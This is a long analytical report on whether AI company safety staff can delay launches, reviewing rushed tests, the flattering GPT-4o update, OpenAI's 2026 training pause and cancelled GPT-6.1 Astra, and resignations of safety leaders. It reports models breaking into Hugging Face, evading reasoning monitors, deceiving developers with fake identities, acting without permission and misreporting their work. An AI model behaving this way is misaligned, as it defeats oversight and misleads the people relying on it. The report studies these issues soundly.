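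Pressure to meet launch dates and the personal consequences of objecting probably still apply. Neither depends on the danger being close, unlike the surge of warnings just before the assistant stepped onto the plank. Reorganisation may matter too, because a tester who has just changed managers has to win trust again before their warnings have much influence.

Company-level questionnaires, such as the Future of Life Institute's, can show which procedures a developer has, but not whether testers use them or get an answer. A survey of safety staff would need to ask about the last serious concern each person had: whether they raised it, how long before the launch, who replied, and whether anything changed. Researchers should compare the answers with test reports and launch records, since nearly a quarter of the people in the second plank experiment gave a wrong account of what they had done only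 minutes earlier.

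## AI releases with shortened testing, and releases delayed or cancelled

OpenAI has launched models after testing that some of its staff considered rushed, but in 2026 it also paused training and cancelled a planned launch over safety. Anthropic and Google have kept the models that are best at hacking from the general public. Executives made some of these decisions, and nobody has said publicly who made several others. The clearest case of formal authority being used to delay a launch involves OpenAI's board committee, whose members are directors, not safety staff.

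### The Bing test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft was preparing to add GPT-4, a then unreleased OpenAI model, to its Bing search engine. Microsoft tried an early version of the model on some users in India without first getting the required approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board.

The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard about the tests from others. Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used OpenAI's models. After investigating further, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests in advance, although it approved them later. Companies seldom admit such things unless they are true, so there is little doubt that the tests began without the board's approval.

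According to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors found out by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had brought it up. Natasha McCauley, then a director, later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board doubted whether it could trust what the chief executive told it, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

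The Deployment Safety Board formally had a veto, but Microsoft could start the test without asking it. Microsoft had only broken an agreement with a partner, whereas a drug company that ships an uncertified batch breaks the law. Because the board later gave its approval, Microsoft faced almost no consequences for the breach.

A second allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Hagey had reported a similar story before the trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume the allegation was true, and the expert replied that a board should not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This testimony is not evidence that Altman did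 what Molo alleged.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had about a week to run its tests, and that company leaders had set the date and sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. Some employees thought the process had failed.

A member of the testing team agreed that the schedule had been squeezed but said a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The two sides therefore agree on the facts and disagree mainly about whether a week was enough.

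The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had worked very long days without time to double-check their results, and that a further analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its August safety report, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness in text slightly above the line between low and medium risk, and its rules at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. If both accounts refer to the same finding, it probably would not have blocked the launch, but staff could not have known that when the model was released in May.

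The party invitations are more worrying than the length of the tests because they suggest that the leaders expected the model to pass and had not planned for a failure. A safety team can still object in that situation, but it has to ask for much more than it would if the release decision had been open all along.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report that month, a spokesperson said the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it wasn't very fair to describe the testing as reduced.

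Companies were also publishing safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one that week, saying it was not a frontier model. It had launched its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which called it a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model then available, and had still not published a safety report for it. Fortune reported that this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, according to Obsolete.

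A company that publishes a report late may have finished testing on time and been slow to write up the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were late until the report appears, and by then people are already using the model.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, praise poor ideas, and encourage their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

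The best source is OpenAI's explanation, published in early May. The automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the positive signs from users, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its launch tests measured flattery.

This is the clearest public example of a company overruling its testers after hearing their doubts. The testers had only an impression to set against the launch supporters' data. People at Chevron's refinery had similarly doubted their own unease because the corrosion figures were reassuring.

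A feeling that an update is slightly off isn't necessarily reason enough to let any tester block it, because testers probably have that feeling about many harmless changes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they are right. But holding the update for two days to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm, and it might have been long enough to identify the problem, since users noticed the flattery almost at once. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

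### What a short test can find

Whether a short test is enough depends on what the testers are looking for. Suppose a model gives a dishonest account of its work in 3% of office tasks. A tester who runs 100 separate tasks has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a computer can run those tasks in an afternoon. If the model does it only once in 10,000 tasks, 100 tasks would give about a 1% chance of catching it, and the tester would need roughly 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. A company with enough computing power could run those in a day or two.

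Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. Developers also test earlier versions of a model during training, so a week of tests on the final version may follow months of earlier testing. Those earlier tests help only if the final version behaves like the versions tested.

Other parts of the work are hard to speed up, even with more computers. Experts need time to think of new ways to make a model misbehave, and staff need time to understand a strange result and fix its cause. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

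OpenAI might not have caught the flattery with more time either, because none of its existing tests measured it.

The length of testing is therefore weak evidence of its quality. It would be more useful to know whether staff finished the planned tests before the decision, whether anyone had time to check the results, and whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. Staff seem to have finished the planned tests of GPT-4o before the decision, but the reporting casts doubt on the other two points.

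### Two approaches in July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed, for the second time, the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes Altman's announcement that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas".

OpenAI released the model in August. It had first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the High level. Altman announced the delay, but it isn't publicly known whether the advisory group or anyone else on the safety staff had asked for it. The delay fits the theoretical argument that extra checks are most valuable when a company cannot undo a release.

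That same month xAI released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, which safety researchers at rival companies criticised. A safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a short report in August, about six weeks after the launch. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the delay is clearer evidence of a lack of openness than of a lack of testing.

### Two launches on one day

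Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's safety report on Opus 4.6 describes how staff, working under time pressure, used the model to debug the software for its own tests and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a badly behaved model could use this role to distort the tests.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, received an early version of an Anthropic model 12 days before its launch. The model's output mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo doubted its usual experiments would reveal much. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model without one.

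This is a better example of time limiting a test than most of the complaints about OpenAI, because the outside experts knew what they wanted to do and could not do it before the launch. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and other developers may have had similar problems without reporting them.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for hacking. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required protections against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

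### Adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotic content. OpenAI's wellness advisory council unanimously warned against the feature, and in March 2026 the company shelved it indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026).

That article, which is not a strong source, also links the decision to a shift from consumer products to business customers and coding tools. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises. The council got the outcome it wanted five months later, for reasons that may have had little to do with its advice.

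### Models for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, judged it too dangerous for the public, and offered it to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could use a similar model. About 40 more organisations followed, and by June the number had reached 150 in more than 15 countries. These figures come from a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

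Withholding a model works only if access to it is secure. According to the same post, a group on the chat service Discord got around the restriction by guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access.

Google gives only vetted defenders access to a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with looser restrictions on hacking, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's commentary, concludes that all three companies now withhold their most capable hacking configurations from general sale.

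A company that restricts a release still gets customers and publicity, so a sales team might also have proposed the restriction. Restricted releases are therefore weaker evidence of safety staff's influence than cancelled ones. Nobody has published an account of who at Anthropic first recommended withholding Mythos, or whether anyone objected.

### Two formal requests for delay

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter recalled no pushback. Many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model.

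The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot delay a launch by reviewing it slowly, but a launch awaiting the committee's final review apparently has to wait until the committee's questions are answered. A committee in that position can often slow a release without confronting anyone.

Kolter's testimony was under oath and firsthand, so it is strong evidence that the requests happened. It is much weaker evidence of how well the committee works, because Kolter had an interest in showing it to be effective and did not give the dates, the models or the lengths of the delays. OpenAI has not published these details, although Not For Private Gain has asked it to. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respected the committee, or that it asked for delays of only a few days.

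The testimony predates the better-known decisions of August and September 2026, so the two requests cannot include them. The requests may even predate the October 2025 agreements that strengthened the committee's authority.

### The training pause of August 2026

After discovering in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

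According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and announced the next day that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House that it planned to delay the release.

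On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made them more urgent. The large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

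The pause was much narrower than the stand-down at Los Alamos. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems before other work. Reviewing the work item by item was slower than restarting everything together, but it let managers match each halt to the danger of the work involved.

It still caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research", though the company gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the company's investigation of the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of idle research.

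OpenAI's posts use "we" for every decision, so they do not show whether safety staff ordered the pause, recommended it or only carried it out. Axios reported that Altman said on X the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Executives also had two unusually strong reasons to stop. A written rule required it at the Critical level, and a break-in was already public. The episode therefore gives little indication of what would happen if safety staff asked for a pause based on weaker evidence unknown outside the company.

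Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A pause could reassure investors that a company was careful or worry them that its products would be late, so it is hard to say whether the planned share sale made OpenAI more or less likely to pause.

### What the extra weeks did for Astra

By 1 September, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had also built tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which the tasks were very hard and the model could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

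OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after slowing its release. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the company's launch-day report, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledged that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to try. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue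 against accurate security reviews.

These findings may be consistent with OpenAI's. The institute used different tests, and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Still, the findings suggest that the delay mainly improved what OpenAI had chosen to measure. Extra time is most useful when someone outside the original team also helps decide how to use it.

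### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was supposed to handle complex tasks with less human supervision. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. She said it had also done worse on "scope authorization", because it would continue with a task without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes this part of the article.

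Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes the first problem more specifically, saying that the model did not always accurately report what it had done. This is very similar to the imagined tester's finding that the model listed checks it had never made in six of 200 runs. The cancellation shows that such a finding can stop a major launch, even though it is far from proof of a catastrophe.

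The comparison with the previous model probably helped. People can see that a new model is more dishonest than the one it would replace without agreeing on how much dishonesty is acceptable. A rule against launching models that do worse than their predecessors would give safety staff a clear condition for stopping a launch, without an outside standard. But it would allow any faults the predecessor had, and the institute's report on GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day as the cancellation.

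It is not publicly known who decided to cancel the release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Jain explained the decision and that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jain's team may have recommended the cancellation to executives who agreed, or the executives or the board committee may have insisted on it. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate would normally have the final say.

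News of the cancellation came at an awkward time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Reece suspected that OpenAI had arranged the article to lower expectations for the conference. Some people will probably also suspect that a company calls its model dangerous to make it sound powerful. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many people who work on AI sincerely fear it and investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns.

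OpenAI could also tolerate the delay because it still had a recent flagship to sell. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. It also planned to build later versions from the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Customers waited perhaps a month or so longer for an improved model.

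Jackson agrees with the decision but objects that a private company made it. OpenAI's competitors might not make the same choice, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI to fix the faults. The objection is sound, though outside approval of the launch would not have dealt with risks inside the company. Kanchwala reports that in the week before the cancellation, OpenAI announced another temporary halt to training its top models, this time on tasks that involved outside tools.

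### Staff who think the strongest models are unsafe

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests and that sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

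Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The article, which draws on two dozen sources, is good evidence that serious disagreement exists within the companies. It is a poor guide to how many employees share each view, because the companies employ thousands of people and those with strong concerns are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. The article doesn't describe a particular launch that safety staff opposed and executives approved.

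OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security, and said it might hold back again even at a cost.

A veto that covers only public launches could backfire if a company responded by keeping its most dangerous models for internal use, where they would have access to the company's own systems.

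### Power or persuasion

Safety staff rarely stopped a launch on their own authority in these episodes. The testers who disliked the flattering update could only give their opinion. The Deployment Safety Board had authority over the Bing test, but Microsoft bypassed the board. Kolter's committee used its authority at least twice, and OpenAI's staff presumably supplied much of the information behind its requests.

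The outcomes of the August pause and GPT-6.1 Astra cannot alone show whether safety staff have a veto or only make recommendations, because a launch is delayed in either case if executives agree with the staff. The difference is visible only when they disagree, and companies rarely publish their disagreements. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date and wording of the safety staff's recommendation on each major launch, with the name of whoever accepted or rejected it.

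The known episodes are a biased sample, like accident reports. Companies announce delays that make them look responsible, and unhappy employees tell reporters about launches that seemed rushed. Launches without a dispute attract little attention.

The episodes allow a rough check of the prediction that companies cut testing short when a rival is about to launch. GPT-4o fits well, since the reporting suggests that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google. Claude Opus 4.6 may fit too, although the time pressure Anthropic described could have had other causes. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not fit, because OpenAI gave up a launch while customers were threatening to leave for Anthropic. But by then the company had been through a summer of public security incidents, and another failure might have hurt it more than a month's delay.

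## What safety leaders said when they left AI companies

Since 2024, several former safety staff have described disagreements that their companies kept private, mostly at OpenAI. They complained that products came before safety, that their teams lacked computing power, and that they no longer trusted the company's leaders. Of the nine whose complaints were clear enough to classify, none said they left because safety staff could not stop a launch, although two described a safety review that someone had bypassed. Many other safety leaders left without publicly giving a safety reason.

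### Products and computing power

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025) and that disagreements with OpenAI's leaders had come to a head. He also wanted the company to put more resources into preparing for stronger models, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's departing safety leaders.

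Some evidence supports the complaint about resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never got what it was promised. The promise had no yearly schedule, so a shortfall after ten months did not strictly break it, but OpenAI then dissolved the team. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

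Sutskever made no such complaint. According to Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and suggested he was leaving for a personal project. He later founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). She left at the end of 2024. When OpenAI dissolved her team, she could have looked for another job there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, Piedmont Exedra reported. In May 2026 she testified for Elon Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit against the company. She said that people often talked about safety when she joined in 2021, but that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

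In cross-examination, OpenAI's side pointed out that developing AI takes enormous computing power, which the company got through deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably needed a lot of funding, but said the computing power used for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had told both sides this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". So the jury heard why Campbell left, but the court did not examine whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

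### Loss of trust in leaders

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence in the company. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August. Kokotajlo described those who left as "individually giving up". He also said that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized" and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish.

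Kokotajlo already had doubts before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, soon rehired him, and lost three directors who cared about AGI safety. He said "there was no turning back" after that.

As Kokotajlo remembered it, the plan in 2022 was for AI companies to measure dangerous abilities, promise to respond to them, and use the results as a template for laws. He called OpenAI's later opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill, "a betrayal of the plan". This is weaker evidence of a broken promise than the missing computing power, because a company could support the plan and still dislike a particular bill. OpenAI responded to the interview by saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial.

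Losing 14 people out of 30 is good evidence that something unusual happened to the group. If 15% of staff normally left each year, a group that size would lose four or five. But the departures don't show that everyone left for Kokotajlo's reasons. One of those who left, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, moved to Anthropic and said publicly that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

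The most specific allegation about a launch comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who was not on the safety staff. She testified in a video deposition that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

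Murati's account is firsthand and under oath, so it is much stronger evidence than the lawyer's allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which may concern the same model. If she is right, the safety board's authority depended on executives being honest about when it applied. After leaving, Kokotajlo made a related complaint to The New York Times about Microsoft's unapproved test in India.

### Leaving to speak more freely

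Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready for AGI, resigned in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said he was leaving because the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him, he wanted to be less biased, and he had done much of what he set out to do there.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He also encouraged people to work at OpenAI, particularly on safety.

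Brundage had already told the executives and the board what he thought was missing. Some readers inferred that they had ignored him, but he did not say so. He could have run out of advice to give whether or not they had followed it.

In his farewell message to colleagues, Brundage argued that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. He had some basis for this, having often raised concerns during his six years at the company, but a senior adviser probably risks less by speaking up than a junior tester does.

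Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. He also said the company had acted responsibly.

### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

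Robinson published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that these failures were growing as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

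In one of his examples, OpenAI had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face break-in, but a model in training still got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay.

Robinson thought the debate should go beyond rules and laws to the culture inside AI companies. What happened at Chevron's refinery supports this view, since workers there had a written right to stop the job and none used it. But Robinson did not expect OpenAI to change its culture on its own. He and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, and he wanted stronger incentives for safety from outside the company.

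OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This is a fair answer to the complaint about releases, given the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reported five days before the essay appeared. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about failures during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Other departures in 2025 and 2026

Some who left worried more about the whole industry than about one company's launches. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", Bot Mutiny reported.

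*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within days of each other in February 2026 and warned of risks. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions under the pressures there. Sharma warned of AI and other dangers to the world, but did not describe a particular launch.

Two other cases involve possible retaliation. Tech Brew (2026) reported that a woman left OpenAI shortly after opposing ChatGPT's planned adult mode and questioning its safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that a former xAI engineer sued the company in June, claiming it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns. These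 are allegations, and the timing of a departure alone does not prove its cause.

Many safety leaders left without any known public complaint. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2024 and helped found Murati's company. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. The reorganisation may have prompted his exit, but he has not publicly objected to it.

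Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists three more departures from that summer: Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The company also lost several business executives at about the same time. An exit by someone with "safety" in their title is not necessarily a protest.

Achiam later criticised OpenAI over its dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. According to 凤凰网, Achiam agreed that researchers should not be free to reveal every technical secret, but thought the company needed to explain what kind of information justified such a serious step.

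### Four reorganised teams

OpenAI has dissolved or reorganised four teams that worked on the dangers or purpose of advanced AI.

| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024, with its work moved into wider research |
| AGI Readiness | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Dissolved in late 2024, with its staff offered other roles |
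| Mission Alignment | Keeping OpenAI's work in line with its mission | Disbanded after its leader, Achiam, became chief futurist |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing protections | Reported disbanded at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as disbanding a team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI does not dispute this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and adds that the people leading this work all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, now studies the risks of self-improving AI.

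Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This could help, because a specialist who works beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner, and other staff can easily ignore a separate team's reports, as Chevron's inspectors found.

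Safety specialists placed within a research organization may come to depend on the managers whose work they assess. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. US nuclear rules, by contrast, require quality staff to be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. Whether the new structure achieves this depends on what happens when Glaese's safety staff want to delay work that her researchers have nearly finished.

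The reorganisations also point to a weakness in proposals to give safety teams a veto. A company can dissolve a team with a veto, just as it can an advisory team, unless someone outside the company protects it.

### How far to trust these accounts

Former staff know things that outsiders don't. Murati took part in the conversation she described, and Robinson oversaw the reports that OpenAI's public safety claims are based on. Leike, Campbell and Robinson worked on different teams and left at different times over more than two years, yet all three described a company preoccupied with products or launches.

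Chen, a manager with the opposite incentive to Robinson's, has confirmed part of Robinson's description of the pace. In the July memo about Heidecke's departure, Chen told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly" and that the company had bigger problems coordinating safety work than ever before, PYMNTS reported. Chen did not concede that the work had become careless.

Some of the witnesses have interests of their own. Leike joined Anthropic, Murati runs a competitor, and Musk, whose lawyers called Campbell as a witness, owns another. Robinson hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, which makes a personal grudge seem less likely.

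Statements from the time of a departure can help check later ones. When Campbell left in 2024, she told colleagues that she could not see a place for her kind of work inside the company. Her 2026 testimony essentially matched this, so Musk's lawyers probably did not shape it much.

Readers of Robinson's essay complained that people who leave AI companies raise ethical concerns only after getting rich, and some wanted them to disclose their shares. Others replied that only people with money can afford to speak, which does not make what they say false. Someone who still holds shares in a company may also lose money by criticising it.

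Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and the practice became public. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. A friendly farewell from before that change is therefore weak evidence that the person was satisfied. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, so people who leave may be unable to describe the launch or test that worried them.

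The views of those who stayed are harder to interpret. These employees may think OpenAI handles safety well, or they may have concerns but agree with Brundage that they can do more good inside. They may also fear for their jobs, and the dismissal of three safety researchers could make others more cautious even if the dismissals were justified. Kokotajlo also suspected groupthink, because incentives and colleagues' opinions shape what seems reasonable at a company. Like accident reports, public resignations can show that particular problems existed but not how common they were.

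### Complaints that a veto could fix

Nine people made complaints that can be classified: Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage, Campbell, Murati, Adler, Sharma, Coxon and Robinson. Some made more than one. The table leaves out the xAI engineer and the woman who opposed adult mode because too little is known about their objections.

| Complaint | Who made it | Could a veto over launches help? |
|---|---|---|
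| Products or launches put first | Leike, Campbell, Robinson | Partly, by delaying a rushed launch |
| Too few resources | Leike | Hardly |
| A plan or promise abandoned | Kokotajlo | Hardly |
| A safety review bypassed | Kokotajlo, Murati | Only if executives could not bypass the veto as well |
| Leaders not trusted | Kokotajlo, Murati | Partly, if the person with the veto saw the evidence directly |
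| Limits on publishing | Kokotajlo, Brundage | No |
| Pressure on staff's values | Sharma | Perhaps |
| An industry taking reckless risks | Adler, Coxon | Only slightly, if other companies kept going |

None of the nine people in the table complained mainly that safety staff lacked the power to stop a release. Two described a review that someone had bypassed, and the other seven raised other concerns. In both cases of bypassing, the review board already existed, so the problem was that people could easily avoid it.

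The seven would not necessarily oppose a veto, and Leike and Robinson might well have used one. But a veto would not have given Leike's team more computing power or saved Campbell's team. For someone like Robinson, who felt too rushed to consider big changes, it might have been one more decision to make in a hurry.
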